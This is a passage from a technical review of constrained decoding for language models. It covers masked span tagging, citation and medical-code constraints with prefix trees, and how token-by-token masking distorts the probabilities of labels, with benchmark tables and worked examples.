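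These three steps assume that the model splits its output into the same tokens as the input, which isn't always so. A tokenizer may split "Hello." into "Hello" and ".", while the model begins its copy with "Hel" and continues with "lo". If the mask permitted only the next input token, it would block this correct copy. LogitMatch therefore permits every token that matches the beginning of the remaining text. Quotation marks cause a similar problem because they can share a token with the text next to them. The token that opens the field may already contain the first word, as in `"London`, and the one that closes it may also include a comma and a line break. The decoder has to track the parts of such tokens separately and apply the copying rule only to the part inside the quotation marks.

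Semin and colleagues report that LogitMatch improves matching on names and grammatical errors, but the gain is uneven. In the table, the model is also asked for occurrence numbers under both matching methods, and tagging runs without a mask.

| Model | Names: matching | Names: LogitMatch | Names: tagging | Grammar: matching | Grammar: LogitMatch | Grammar: tagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 | 72.4 | 73.3 | 15.4 | 21.3 | 27.2 |
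| Mistral Small 24B | 78.3 | 75.2 | 74.1 | 18.6 | 24.4 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.6 | 79.1 | 82.8 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 34.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.2 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 38.6 | 45.1 | 52.9 |

On grammatical errors, LogitMatch added about six points for three of the four models. On names, it helped only Gemma 4. One possible reason is that without a mask, the program drops any phrase it cannot find in the input, while a mask forces the model to produce a phrase that does occur there, which may be the wrong one. Tagging did best on grammatical errors with every model. Matching is at a disadvantage there because a missing word has no text to list, so the prompt had to ask for the word before the gap.

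LogitMatch does not distinguish between identical phrases. In "Paris Hilton left Paris.", the answer "Paris" matches both occurrences exactly. On the random word sequences, Llama 3.3 scored 47.4 with LogitMatch and 48.5 with ordinary matching. With occurrence numbers, the scores were 86.3 and 86.5, so the improvement came entirely from the numbering.

Tagging would settle the question, since each tag has a position in the text. Semin and colleagues tried to constrain tagging in the same way but gave up because some tokens contain both text and part of a tag.

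### Constrained tagging

Štulc and Drchal solved that problem in October 2026. They prompt the model to return the input with every span written as `<SPAN><LABEL>PER</LABEL>Paris Hilton</SPAN>`. The mask ensures that removing the tags from a complete answer leaves exactly the input. The method works with existing models, and a new task needs only a new prompt and label set.

To find the tokens that continue the copy, the decoder uses a prefix tree of the whole vocabulary, as llguidance does, with one branch per byte. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, but "é" takes two, and some tokens contain only one of them. The decoder follows the remaining input down the tree and collects every token it passes. If the input continues with "London", these might be "L", "Lon" and "London". The search stops at the first byte with no matching branch, so it takes at most as many steps as the longest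 token has bytes, however long the input is.

Because short tokens are always available, a span can begin or end in the middle of a word. In the translation data that Štulc and Drchal used, 22 percent of the marked errors begin or end mid-word, typically because only the ending of a word is wrong.

A copy cursor records how much of the input the model has already written. When the model opens or closes a tag, the cursor gives the position, and no later search is necessary. A finite-state machine with four states decides where tags may appear. Its main states are OUTSIDE, for copying text between spans, TAG, for writing the opening tag and its label, and SPAN, for copying text inside a span. With labels for people, organisations, places and everything else, the example runs as follows:

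| Characters copied | State | The mask permits | The model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | OUTSIDE | the start of "Paris", or an opening tag | an opening tag |
| 0 | TAG | PER, ORG, LOC or MISC | PER |
| 0 | SPAN | the start of "Paris" | "Paris" |
| 5 | SPAN | the start of " Hilton", or a closing tag | " Hilton" |
| 12 | SPAN | the start of " left", or a closing tag | a closing tag |
| 12 | OUTSIDE | the start of " left", or an opening tag | " left" |
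| 17 | OUTSIDE | the start of " Paris", or an opening tag | a space and an opening tag |
| 18 | TAG | PER, ORG, LOC or MISC | LOC |
| 18 | SPAN | the start of "Paris" | "Paris" |
| 23 | SPAN | the full stop, or a closing tag | a closing tag |

The mask allows the answer to end only after the full stop. The second "Paris" occupies characters 18 to 23, which distinguishes it from the first.

At character 17, the model writes the space and the tag's opening bracket as a single token, which comes naturally because many tokenizers join a space to whatever follows it. The decoder accepts this token, moves the cursor past the space and keeps the space in the text. The earlier attempt failed on tokens like this.

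Štulc and Drchal added three rules after seeing plausible but wrong output. Tags may not open or close between the bytes of one character. If the input contains `<`, the decoder copies it as text, and no tag may open at that point. Empty spans, which mark the place of a missing word, are allowed only for labels that need them.

The mask still leaves the model a great deal of choice. Suppose that spans begin and end only at the edges of words, and leave the full stop aside. With four labels, the number $a_n$ of legal ways to tag $n$ words follows the rule

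$$a_n = a_{n-1} + 4\,(a_0 + a_1 + \dots + a_{n-1}), \qquad a_0 = 1.$$

The first term counts the taggings in which the last word has no tag, and the second counts those in which a labelled span ends at the last word. For the four words of "Paris Hilton left Paris" this gives 985 taggings that all reproduce the sentence exactly, though only one is correct.

Štulc and Drchal let a model reason freely before it answers, and switch the mask on when it closes its reasoning. If the mask applied from the first step, the model would have to begin copying at once. Some models may skip the reasoning, so the first step permits either the marker that opens the reasoning or the beginning of a constrained answer.

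### Results on six datasets

Štulc and Drchal tested six open models from the Gemma, Qwen and gpt-oss families, the largest with 117 billion parameters. The tasks were to find names in English news (CoNLL-2003) and in texts in 12 languages (UniversalNER), insults and threats in social media posts (Toxic Spans), answers to questions in legal passages (LegalQAEval), errors in machine translations (ESA-MT) and grammatical errors in learners' essays (MultiGEC).

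Of 255,312 constrained answers, 56 (0.022 percent) failed to reproduce the input, but none contained a copying error. Either the model never finished reasoning, so there was no answer to constrain, or it reached the 18,000-token limit while copying and left the text correct but incomplete.

The failure rate was much higher for long inputs than for short ones. For the two datasets of names, Štulc and Drchal also made inputs by joining 64 sentences, to imitate long documents. These inputs produced only 2,382 of the answers but 46 of the failures, a rate of 1.9 percent. The other 252,930 answers included ten failures.

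With the same prompts and no mask, 34.6 percent of the answers miscopied the input. Štulc and Drchal gave such answers no credit for any span, however small the error. When the text didn't match, Semin and colleagues had instead searched for the nearest occurrence of each tagged phrase. With Gemma 4 31B, their unmasked tagging scored 88.9 on UniversalNER and 52.9 on MultiGEC, against 88.8 and 50.7 for constrained tagging. With Qwen3-8B, unmasked tagging was ahead by 3.1 and 11.5 points. On translation errors, constrained tagging was slightly behind with Gemma 4 and 3.4 points ahead with Qwen3-8B. The two groups used different prompts, so their results are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a tolerant search can recover many of the spans that strict scoring discards.

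The other main comparison was with context-based prompting, a form of matching in which the model lists each span with a few surrounding words. These words distinguish repeated phrases, but the model has to copy them correctly. It miscopied them for 8.5 percent of its spans overall and 22.4 percent on the legal passages, and the program could not locate those spans. Adding XGrammar to enforce the JSON format and the label set did not help. The failure rate was then 9.2 percent, and F1 changed by at most 1.8 points in either direction. The JSON grammar constrains the form of the list but allows any string of words as an entry.

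Constrained tagging lost no spans this way, but it was not the most accurate method overall. The scores below are averages over the three models that Štulc and Drchal ran with every method, each at two reasoning settings.

| Dataset | Tagging, no mask | Constrained tagging | Context-based prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 57.1 | 70.4 | 77.1 |
| UniversalNER | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.0 |
| Toxic Spans | 24.2 | 16.9 | 27.9 |
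| LegalQAEval | 32.4 | 34.4 | 33.4 |
| ESA-MT | 7.8 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| MultiGEC | 21.5 | 24.7 | 37.6 |

Context-based prompting scored clearly higher on four datasets, even though it lost some spans to miscopying. The methods scored about the same on the other two. The smallest model, Gemma 4 E2B, accounts for much of the gap. With reasoning off, the mask raised that model's score on CoNLL-2003 from 11.3 to 56.4, still below the 71.5 it reached by listing spans with their context.

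### Wrong spans in a perfect copy

On CoNLL-2003, the spans that the models returned divide as follows:

| Share of returned spans (%) | Constrained tagging | Context-based prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 58.9 | 70.1 |
| Right label, wrong boundaries | 12.8 | 3.7 |
| Right boundaries, wrong label | 10.2 | 9.8 |
| Both wrong | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| No correct span at that place | 14.7 | 13.7 |

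Tagging makes the model decide at every point of the text whether to open a span, and Štulc and Drchal found that it tends to open too many. On the legal passages, half of which contain no answer to the question, the correct annotations average 0.54 spans per passage and 63 characters per span. Constrained tagging produced 1.13 spans per passage, averaging 138 characters each, and only 7.2 percent of them were entirely correct. Because it opens more spans, it also missed the fewest correct ones on every dataset. On CoNLL-2003 it missed 2.9 percent, compared with 6.1 percent for context-based prompting. For a person who checks each suggestion, deleting a wrong span may be easier than noticing a missing one.

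The mask probably adds to the excess of spans. Without it, Gemma 4 E2B stopped after an average of 32 tokens on the legal passages and failed to reproduce 99 percent of them. With the mask, the model has to copy each passage to the end and can keep opening spans as it goes. Its score rose from 2.1 to 11.2, so some of the new spans were correct, but context-based prompting reached 38.6 with the same model.

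On Toxic Spans, the mask lowered the average from 24.2 to 16.9. Almost half of those posts have no span that a majority of the annotators agreed on. On these posts, an answer that miscopies the text and loses its spans doesn't hurt the score, whereas the mask keeps every span, including the unwanted ones. Stronger models could also lose accuracy. With the mask on, Qwen3.8-27B with a low level of reasoning fell from 70.6 to 54.4 on UniversalNER.

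Even spans with perfect boundaries often had the wrong label. Across all the models, 31.7 percent of the correctly delimited organisations in CoNLL-2003 were labelled as locations. The prompt defined sports teams as organisations, and news reports often refer to a team by the name of its city, which may explain some of these errors. In the translation data, the models labelled 71.8 percent of the correctly delimited minor errors as major. In all these cases, the models copied the text exactly and used a label from the permitted set.

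Zhang and colleagues found the same limit when they asked for one particular passage instead of a tagged copy. Exact matches averaged 51.6 percent with a simple mask that permits only continuations found in the source, and 51.9 percent without it, because the mask does not indicate where the requested passage begins and ends. The masked models got nothing right on contracts, where the clauses had to go inside JSON strings. A quotation mark inside a JSON string needs a backslash that the source does not have, so a literal copy can break the format.

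Their own method, CopyGen, trains a small add-on to predict when to start and stop. They had noticed that a model usually scores the correct next token far above the alternatives, and that errors cluster where the margin is narrow. The add-on adjusts the scores mainly where the margin is narrow. It raised exact matches to 70.3 percent without changing the underlying model. Because it learns where to stop from examples, it can learn the wrong place, and it offers no guarantee comparable to that of constrained tagging.

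### Conditions and costs

The guarantee of constrained tagging holds only if the model finishes both its reasoning and its copy within the token limit, which is harder with longer inputs. On the joined UniversalNER sentences, 13.7 percent of answers from Qwen3.8-27B with low reasoning and 9.8 percent of those from gpt-oss-20b with medium reasoning were incomplete. Like any mask, constrained tagging also needs access to the token probabilities. Unicode, the standard encoding for text, allows some accented letters to be stored in two ways, so a program first converts the input to one standard form. The copy is exact relative to that converted text.

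The mask takes almost no time. Štulc and Drchal measured 19.5 tokens per second with it and 19.4 without. The extra computation comes from writing out the whole input. On the legal passages, which are long and contain few spans, constrained tagging generated 3.6 times as many tokens as context-based prompting when the models did not reason. When they did, the ratio fell to 1.3 because reasoning made up much of the output in both methods.

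On the learners' essays, which had 14 errors each, tagging produced shorter output than matching. For matching, the model added several words of context to each of the 14 phrases, which made the list longer than the essay. The formulas of Semin and colleagues give tagging more than twice the length of matching, but they assume a list of phrases without context.

Accuracy on long inputs depended heavily on the model. With constrained tagging on CoNLL-2003, Gemma 4 31B scored 84.7 when given one sentence at a time and 86.6 when given 64 sentences joined together. On the same comparison, Gemma 4 E2B, with reasoning off, dropped from 56.4 to 8.5, and only 5 percent of the characters it marked in the joined text belonged to a correct span with the right label.

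## Document references and medical codes

A program that answers legal questions has to show which documents it relied on, often by giving identifiers instead of quotations. Uğur, Yılmaz and colleagues (2025) tested this on Turkish legal documents in *Guided Decoding and Its Critical Role in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them. The model had to cite its passages by identifiers such as `344.0321.DOR.2021_1630505603_page_623`, each between a pair of tags. They ran two open models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, under each of three engines that enforced the format: Outlines, XGrammar and LM Format Enforcer.

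Some references were still wrong. A program extracted the identifiers from each answer and counted as false positives any that were not on the question's reference list. The prompt contained zero, one or two example exchanges.

| False positives (%) | Examples | Outlines | XGrammar | LM Format Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
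| Qwen2.5 72B | 2 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 3.20 | 3.08 | 3.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

The highest rate is about 157 of 4,909 references, and the lowest is 1 of 1,622. For Llama, including one example exchange made far more difference than the choice of engine, although the question sets also differed in size. Two engines that correctly enforce the same rule permit the same tokens, as Xu and Bouyarmane prove for fixed lists, so the differences between engines are probably due to chance or implementation details. The tables include no run without an engine, so the number of errors the constraint prevented cannot be calculated from them.

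A rule that fixes only the format still allows many wrong references. Suppose the rule fixes the letters and punctuation of the identifier above and leaves its 24 digits open. It then permits $10^{24}$ identifiers, though the search may have returned only ten. The model can change one digit of the page number and cite a page that the search did not return.

A stricter mask would allow only the identifiers that the search returned, though the model could still cite a retrieved page that doesn't support the answer. The mask would need a new prefix tree for each question, but building one is quick. In Xu and Bouyarmane's tests, llguidance prepared lists of 10 and 100 strings in about a millisecond. Uğur and colleagues describe their reference lists both as the correct documents and as the documents in the prompt, so it is unclear how many of their false positives this mask would have removed.

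### Codes that do not exist and codes that do not fit

Medical coding has the same problem with a much longer list. Hospitals and insurers in the United States describe diagnoses with ICD-10-CM, a classification whose 2026 release has 74,719 codes. Yuan, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, give an example of a typical error, in which a model confuses two neighbouring codes for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. For a patient without heart failure, possible outputs compare as follows:

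| Output | Right form | On the list | Right for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| heart disease | no | no | no |
| I11.5 | yes | no | no |
| I11.0 (with heart failure) | yes | yes | no |
| I11.9 (without heart failure) | yes | yes | yes |

A pattern of one letter, two digits, a point and another digit blocks the text "heart disease" but permits I11.5, which is not an official code. A prefix tree of the official codes blocks both. Either constraint permits I11.0 even when it is wrong for the patient, because neither contains any information about them. A tree for billing must also leave out I11, which is a real category, because insurers accept only the most specific codes.

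In *Hybrid-Code v2*, Yu (2025) defines a Type I hallucination as a code that does not exist and a Type II hallucination as a real code for a condition the patient does not have. In the table, I11.5 is Type I and I11.0 is Type II.

In Yu's own system, a model with 7 billion parameters proposes codes, and a program then discards any that are not in the official codebook. This filter, used instead of a mask, eliminates Type I errors. Even with greedy decoding, 9 percent of the codes from GPT-4 without the filter did not exist. Further checks look for evidence in the patient's notes, negations such as "ruled out", and past conditions. These checks can catch some Type II errors, which a mask built from the code list cannot do, but they rely on rules of thumb.

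Yu, who works for the company Zyter|TruCare, reports the share of correct codes as 92 percent in one place and 88 percent in another, so roughly one in ten assigned codes was a real code but the wrong one. Some of these mismatches may be errors in the answer key, since Yu converted it from an older classification and only about a quarter of the conversions are exact.

If a model invents a medical code, a filter can remove it afterward, which leaves a gap. A mask prevents the model from writing an invented code, but the model may write a valid code that is wrong for the record instead. A human coder can notice the gap more easily than the wrong code.

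Many wrong codes are close to the right one. Yuan and colleagues tested models on notes from outpatient visits that two experts had coded. With a simple prompt, the best model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, had an F1 of 43.0. Its score rose to 53.8 when the two most specific levels of each code were ignored.

### Inventing SNOMED codes

SNOMED CT is a larger and more detailed terminology. Each of its concepts has a number, such as 233604007 for pneumonia, and the codes attach to particular phrases in a clinical note. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, worked with 272 hospital discharge summaries, 68 of which formed the test set. They gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the task in four versions:

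- With marked phrases, the prompt listed every phrase that needed a code, and the model supplied the codes from memory.
- With positions, the model found the phrases, gave their character positions and supplied the codes.
- With occurrence numbers, it gave each phrase's text and which occurrence it meant, plus the code.
- With candidates, it found the phrases in the same way, a search program looked up five possible codes for each, and the model chose one.

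| Task | Invented codes (%): GPT | Opus | Sonnet | F1: GPT | Opus | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked phrases | 14.3 | 13.6 | 19.3 | – | – | – |
| Positions | 12.2 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 16.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Occurrence numbers | 13.6 | 10.9 | 17.8 | 55.4 | 61.2 | 44.1 |
| Candidates | 0 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 18.7 | 22.6 | 22.1 |

The low F1 scores with positions partly reflect the models' difficulty with counting characters, which also hurt indexing in span labelling.

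With marked phrases, all three models still invented codes, and in a slightly larger share than with occurrence numbers. A model that finds its own phrases can skip those it cannot code, whereas the prompt with marked phrases required a numeric code for every one. The worst cases were abbreviations from blood tests, such as MCV and MCH. For MCV, the average volume of red blood cells, GPT-5.2 sometimes gave 787-2, which is the correct code for this measurement in a different system, LOINC.

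Nearly all the invented codes also broke SNOMED's format rules. With marked phrases, 34.5 percent of the distinct codes from Opus did not exist, and 34.1 percent were malformed. The error was usually in the last digit, a check digit calculated from the digits before it. Checking this digit after generation would have caught most of the invented codes.

Building the check-digit test into a mask would be a mistake. The mask would let a code end only after a matching digit, so the model would write well-formed codes that mostly still did not exist, and the test would no longer catch them. To exclude invented codes, the mask has to contain a current list of codes. When the model was given no candidate codes, about 4 to 5 percent of the distinct codes it wrote were real ones that SNOMED had since retired, and a tree built from an old release would permit them.

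### When the right code is not among the candidates

Searching for candidates cut the rate of invented codes almost to zero without a mask. The prompt asked the models to choose from the list of five candidates, and they nearly always did. Opus invented one code, for "leptomeningeal enhancement", and Sonnet invented one for "foot drop". A mask that permitted only the five candidates would have prevented both errors. Commercial services could enforce a list this short. According to Xu and Bouyarmane, Google's service stops working at about 120 permitted values, and OpenAI's has a limit of 1,000.

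The F1 scores, however, were less than half of those with occurrence numbers. One likely reason is that the list often lacked the right code. For a phrase to get the right code, the model has to find the phrase, the search has to return the code, and the model has to choose it. If these steps succeed at rates $e$, $r$ and $s$, each measured on the cases that passed the step before, the share of phrases coded correctly is

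$$\text{recall} = e \times r \times s.$$

Born and colleagues do not report how often the right code was among the five candidates, so the three rates in this example are made up. Suppose the model finds 70 percent of the phrases, the search returns the right code for half of those, and the model picks the right code three times out of four when it is returned. Recall is then 26 percent, about what Opus and Sonnet achieved. If the model always picked correctly, recall would be 35 percent. A mask over the candidates cannot raise that limit, and it would stop the model from writing a correct code that it remembered but the search had missed.

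The design of the search suggests that it often was not. The program searched with the extracted phrase, without the surrounding text, and compared it only with SNOMED's official full names. A summary may give a potassium result as "K", for example, and the search had to match that letter to "Serum potassium measurement". Born and colleagues kept the list at five candidates and did not try to improve the search, because they were mainly interested in invented codes.

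Some of the loss may have come from the other steps, since a model can miss a phrase or choose the wrong one of several similar candidates. It could also answer with nine zeros to reject every candidate, which avoids a wrong code but still counts against recall. Many of the codes the models chose were close to the expected ones. On a measure that gave partial credit for similar meanings, the candidate method scored 41 to 45 percent, against 17 to 27 percent with occurrence numbers.

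Which method scores better depends on the measure. For each concept, Born and colleagues also calculated how much the characters the model assigned its code overlapped with the characters assigned that code in the answer key. By this stricter measure, the candidate method scored 11.7 to 14.6 percent, and occurrence numbers scored 4.8 to 9.0 percent.

Another reason to doubt the high F1 scores is that Opus coded 45.3 percent of the phrases correctly when the prompt marked them all, yet its recall was 55.3 percent when it also had to find them. Recall should not normally rise when the task gets harder, so the scoring may give some credit for phrases that were found but given the wrong code. Invented codes clearly fell, but it is unclear how much accuracy was lost.

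The authors work for Emtelligent, which sells one of the coding systems compared. They used a commercial engine to add and replace labels in the test data, and acknowledge that this favours their own product. The product's F1 of 89.9 therefore cannot be compared fairly with the language models' scores. KIRI, an open dictionary-based system that cannot invent a code, scored 77.6 after training on the revised labels.

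Choosing from candidates can work much better than this. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on 437 clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese. The models chose codes from search results for ICPC-2, a primary care classification with about 1,300 categories, and 28 of them reached an F1 above 80. With ten search results, OpenAI's o3 scored 86.9. It scored 89.2 on the cases where the results included a suitable code, so missing candidates lowered its overall score by only 2.3 points.

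The search was much stronger in this study. It covered 73,563 terms, including acronyms and everyday expressions, and its first result alone scored 80.4. The task was also easier, because the expressions were real search queries and the models did not have to find them in a longer text. In *LLM as Entity Disambiguator for Biomedical Entity-Linking*, Ye and Mitchell (2025) also had a language model choose among candidates, and improved on earlier methods' accuracy by up to 16 points.

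A longer list is more likely to contain the right code, but it also contains more codes that are nearly right. Yuan and colleagues describe this trade-off in their method, which starts with the model's first guess and adds related codes from the ICD-10-CM hierarchy. For the patient above, a guess of I11.0 would add I11.9 to the list. The method depends on the first guess being in the right part of the hierarchy.

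In an earlier study from a different field, *Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Béchard and Marquez Ayala (2024) trained models to turn a request into a workflow, a series of named steps for business software to carry out. They say a grammar could ensure that each step exists but could not show the model which steps the request calls for. When a search program suggested steps to a model with 7 billion parameters, the share of invented steps fell from 13.7 to 1.9 percent, but the overlap with the correct steps barely changed, from 0.669 to 0.672.

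### Masking to a whole terminology

A prefix tree of the whole terminology contains every code, so no candidate is missing. GENRE, the 2021 system by De Cao and colleagues that marked entities in a text, made this approach well known. Given a phrase, it could also generate the name of the matching entry in a knowledge base. It learned to generate these names from examples, and a prefix tree of all the names limited which tokens it could choose at each step.

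GENRE's tree stores each name as a fixed sequence of tokens, so it accepts only one way of splitting the name. Xu and Bouyarmane found that such a tree took 4.5 milliseconds to build for 100 names and 369 milliseconds for 10,000. Their own tree, which stores characters instead of tokens, took 52 milliseconds for 10,000 names.

Names suit a language model better than numbers because the words in them have meaning. In a clinical note, for example, "AS" can stand for aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, or ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammation of the spine. A tree permits both names, and a model that has read about the patient's heart murmur should prefer the first. A program then looks up the code, which works only if each name matches a single entry. In *GRAFT*, several scientific papers can share an identifier, and the system lists them in collection order regardless of the question.

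In *SynCABEL*, Remaki, Gérardin and colleagues (2026) applied GENRE's method to SNOMED CT, a medical terminology, and UMLS, which combines many medical vocabularies. They trained Llama 3 8B on texts in which experts had linked phrases to concepts. The input marked the phrase and gave its general type, such as disorder. The tree contained only names of that type. The table shows the percentage of phrases for which the model gave exactly the expected concept.

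| Llama 3 8B | English abstracts | French article titles | French drug documents | Spanish case reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 69.0 | 66.4 | 65.5 | 59.9 | 65.2 |
| Mask | 74.4 | 77.5 | 72.9 | 64.2 | 72.3 |
| Mask and synthetic training data | 75.4 | 79.7 | 79.0 | 67.0 | 75.3 |

The first two rows use the same trained model, so the mask alone accounts for the gain of about seven points. Many answers produced without the mask must have been close to a real name without matching it, and the mask turned them into correct ones. With the mask, every answer was a real concept of the right type, but nearly 28 percent were the wrong concept.

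Accuracy depended heavily on whether the training data included the concept. On the Spanish reports, the masked model got 83.0 percent right for concepts it had seen in training and 20.8 percent for concepts it had not, although the tree permitted both equally. To cover more concepts in training, Remaki and colleagues had a larger model write example sentences for more than 276,000 of them. This raised the score for concepts missing from the human-labelled data to 30.2 percent.

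A mismatched code can still be medically correct, because a terminology can have several codes for nearly the same thing. Remaki and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the mismatches in the Spanish reports. With exact matches counted as correct, 72.6 percent of the best model's answers were classified as clinically correct, 11.0 percent as too broad, 5.9 percent as too narrow and 10.5 percent as clinically unrelated to the phrase. These figures are approximate, because GPT-5.2's ratings matched a clinician's on only 66 percent of a sample of 150 mismatches.

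*Learning from Negative Samples in Biomedical Generative Entity Linking* (2024) notes that models under such a mask still struggle to distinguish concepts with similar names but different meanings. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the mask can also distort the choice among permitted names.

Masks also work with codes instead of names. *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (2026), which uses a prefix tree for customs codes, describes an earlier system that was trained on death certificates to assign them ICD-10 codes and could write only valid ones. When Xu and Bouyarmane applied a mask with all 74,719 ICD-10-CM codes to a general-purpose model, every answer was a valid code, but none was correct. Accuracy was also zero when the model answered without the mask and a program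 matched each answer to the most similar code. They attribute the result to the model's inability to handle so many codes.

A model's probabilities can help find wrong codes. Remaki and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the tokens in each answer and kept only answers with an average above 0.9. On the Spanish reports, this raised the share of answers that were correct from 67.0 to 80.8 percent, but lowered the share of all phrases coded correctly to 61.9 percent.

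## Labels that begin with the same words

A prefix tree permits any opening that leads to one of its entries, even if the model would probably have continued to something outside the tree. Once the decoder accepts such an opening, it must finish with an ending the tree allows. In an example from the documentation of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, the prompt is "Name a US president" and the only options are "Donald Duck" and "Millard Fillmore". If the program chooses by the first token alone, it returns "Donald Duck".

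### New Jersey, New York and Boston

Suppose a company has offices in New York and Boston, and a model decides which office should handle each letter. For one letter, the correct answer is Boston. The model gives "New Jersey" a probability of 0.54, "New York" 0.06 and "Boston" 0.40, but the company has no office in New Jersey. For simplicity, each word counts as one token.

One way to apply the label set is to drop New Jersey and rescale the probabilities of the other two answers, which is called conditioning on the permitted set. New York then gets 0.06/0.46, or 13 percent, and Boston gets 0.40/0.46, or 87 percent. Sampling without a mask until a valid label appears gives the same probabilities.

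Masking one token at a time can change the relative probabilities of labels. Suppose the permitted labels are "New York" and "Boston", and the model gives "New" a probability of 0.60 as the first token and "Boston" 0.40. The mask blocks neither, because each begins a permitted label. After "New", the model gives "Jersey" 0.90 and "York" 0.10, but the mask blocks "Jersey", so "York" becomes certain. This raises the probability of "New York" from 0.06 to 0.60.

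| Answer | No mask | Conditioning | Step-by-step mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| New York | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Boston (correct) | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.40 |

All of New Jersey's probability has gone to New York because the two names share a first word, and the decoder accepted that word before the mask blocked the likely next word, "Jersey". This problem occurs when a permitted label begins with the same words as an answer outside the set. If the company also had an office in New Jersey, the mask would block nothing and all three probabilities would stay the same.

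*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the effect with a model asked for a binary string ending in 1. Without a constraint, about 90 percent of its strings ended in 1. Under a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1, the share fell to 30 percent. The model started with 0 about half the time, and the mask then forced it to write 00000.

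### The permitted probabilities along a path

The size of the distortion follows from the formula for a single masked step, which divides a token's probability by the permitted probability $Z$. Multiplying over all the steps of an answer $y$ gives

$$P_{\text{mask}}(y) = \frac{p(y)\cdot \mathbf{1}[y \in S]}{\prod_{t} Z(y_{<t})},$$

where $S$ is the permitted set and $p(y)$ is the model's own probability for the whole answer. For New York, the permitted probability is 1 at the first step and 0.10 at the second, so the result is $0.06/(1 \times 0.10) = 0.60$. For Boston it is $0.40/1 = 0.40$.

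Conditioning instead divides the probability of every permitted answer by the same number, the total probability of the set, which is 0.46 here. Both labels therefore become about 2.2 times as probable, whereas the mask multiplies the probability of New York by 10 and leaves Boston's unchanged. The two methods agree only if the product in the denominator is the same for every permitted answer that the model could give.

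A low permitted probability is harmless if every answer passes through that step. If a schema requires an opening brace and the model gives it only 0.05, the formula divides every answer's probability by the same 0.05. Distortion arises at steps that only some answers pass through. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) points out that quotation marks, field names and delimiters can make the permitted probability low repeatedly within one output. Even at 0.9 per step, the product over twenty steps is 0.12. The paper proposes having the model draft an answer first, so that more of its probability is on permitted tokens when the mask applies.

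A decoder could also condition exactly while choosing one token at a time. It would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing without a mask, would end with a permitted answer. Park and colleagues call this chance the expected future grammaticality. It is 0.10 after "New" and 1 after "Boston", so the weights are $0.60 \times 0.10 = 0.06$ and $0.40 \times 1 = 0.40$, which rescale to 13 and 87 percent. A mask in effect replaces this chance with 1 whenever it is above zero. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states formally that hard masking keeps every output valid but does not in general condition the model on validity.

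The chance is hard to compute because it depends on every possible continuation. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that exact conditioning is #P-hard even for a rule as simple as "the answer has a given length and then ends". This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula, for which nobody knows a fast method. Practical corrections for large sets are therefore approximate, or exact only after enough sampling.

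### A guarantee for the correct answer

Although a mask can distort the choice among labels, it cannot make a permitted correct answer less likely than it was without the mask. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove this for a model that samples its answer from a fixed prompt and a fixed reasoning text. Let $y^*$ be the correct answer, and suppose that it belongs to the permitted set. The indicator in the formula is then 1, and

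$$P_{\text{mask}}(y^*) = \frac{p(y^*)}{\prod_t Z(y^*_{<t})} \ge p(y^*),$$

because each $Z$ is a probability between 0 and 1, and dividing by a product of such numbers cannot lower the result. The gain is strict if, somewhere on the path to the correct answer, the mask blocks a token to which the model gave some probability.

If the label set lacks the right answer, for example because a search missed the right medical code, the mask reduces that answer's probability to zero. If adding the mask also changes the prompt or the reasoning, $p(y^*)$ itself changes and the inequality no longer applies. This second case is central to the dispute over whether constraints harm reasoning.

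In the proof, an answer also counts as correct only if it has the required form. Suppose the correct label is "Boston" and the model gives "Boston" a probability of 0.20, "The Boston office" 0.20 and answers beginning with "New" 0.60. A person reading the unmasked answers would count 40 percent as correct. The mask blocks "The" and rescales the rest, so "Boston" rises to 0.25. The theorem holds, since 0.25 is more than 0.20, but by that person's count accuracy has dropped from 40 to 25 percent.

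In the original example, the mask blocks nothing on the path to Boston, so Boston's probability stays at 0.40, while the probability of the wrong permitted label rises from 0.06 to 0.60. Without the mask, a program could reject every "New Jersey", and 87 percent of the answers it accepted would be right. With the mask, it accepts every answer, and only 40 percent are right. As on Banking77, the mask prevents a program from detecting errors that it could otherwise have caught.

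Greedy decoding does even worse. Without a mask, it picks "New" and then "Jersey", which is an invalid answer. With the mask, it always picks "New" and then "York", so it never returns Boston. This happens even though the mask is exact, meaning that it permits a token if and only if that token can still lead to a label.

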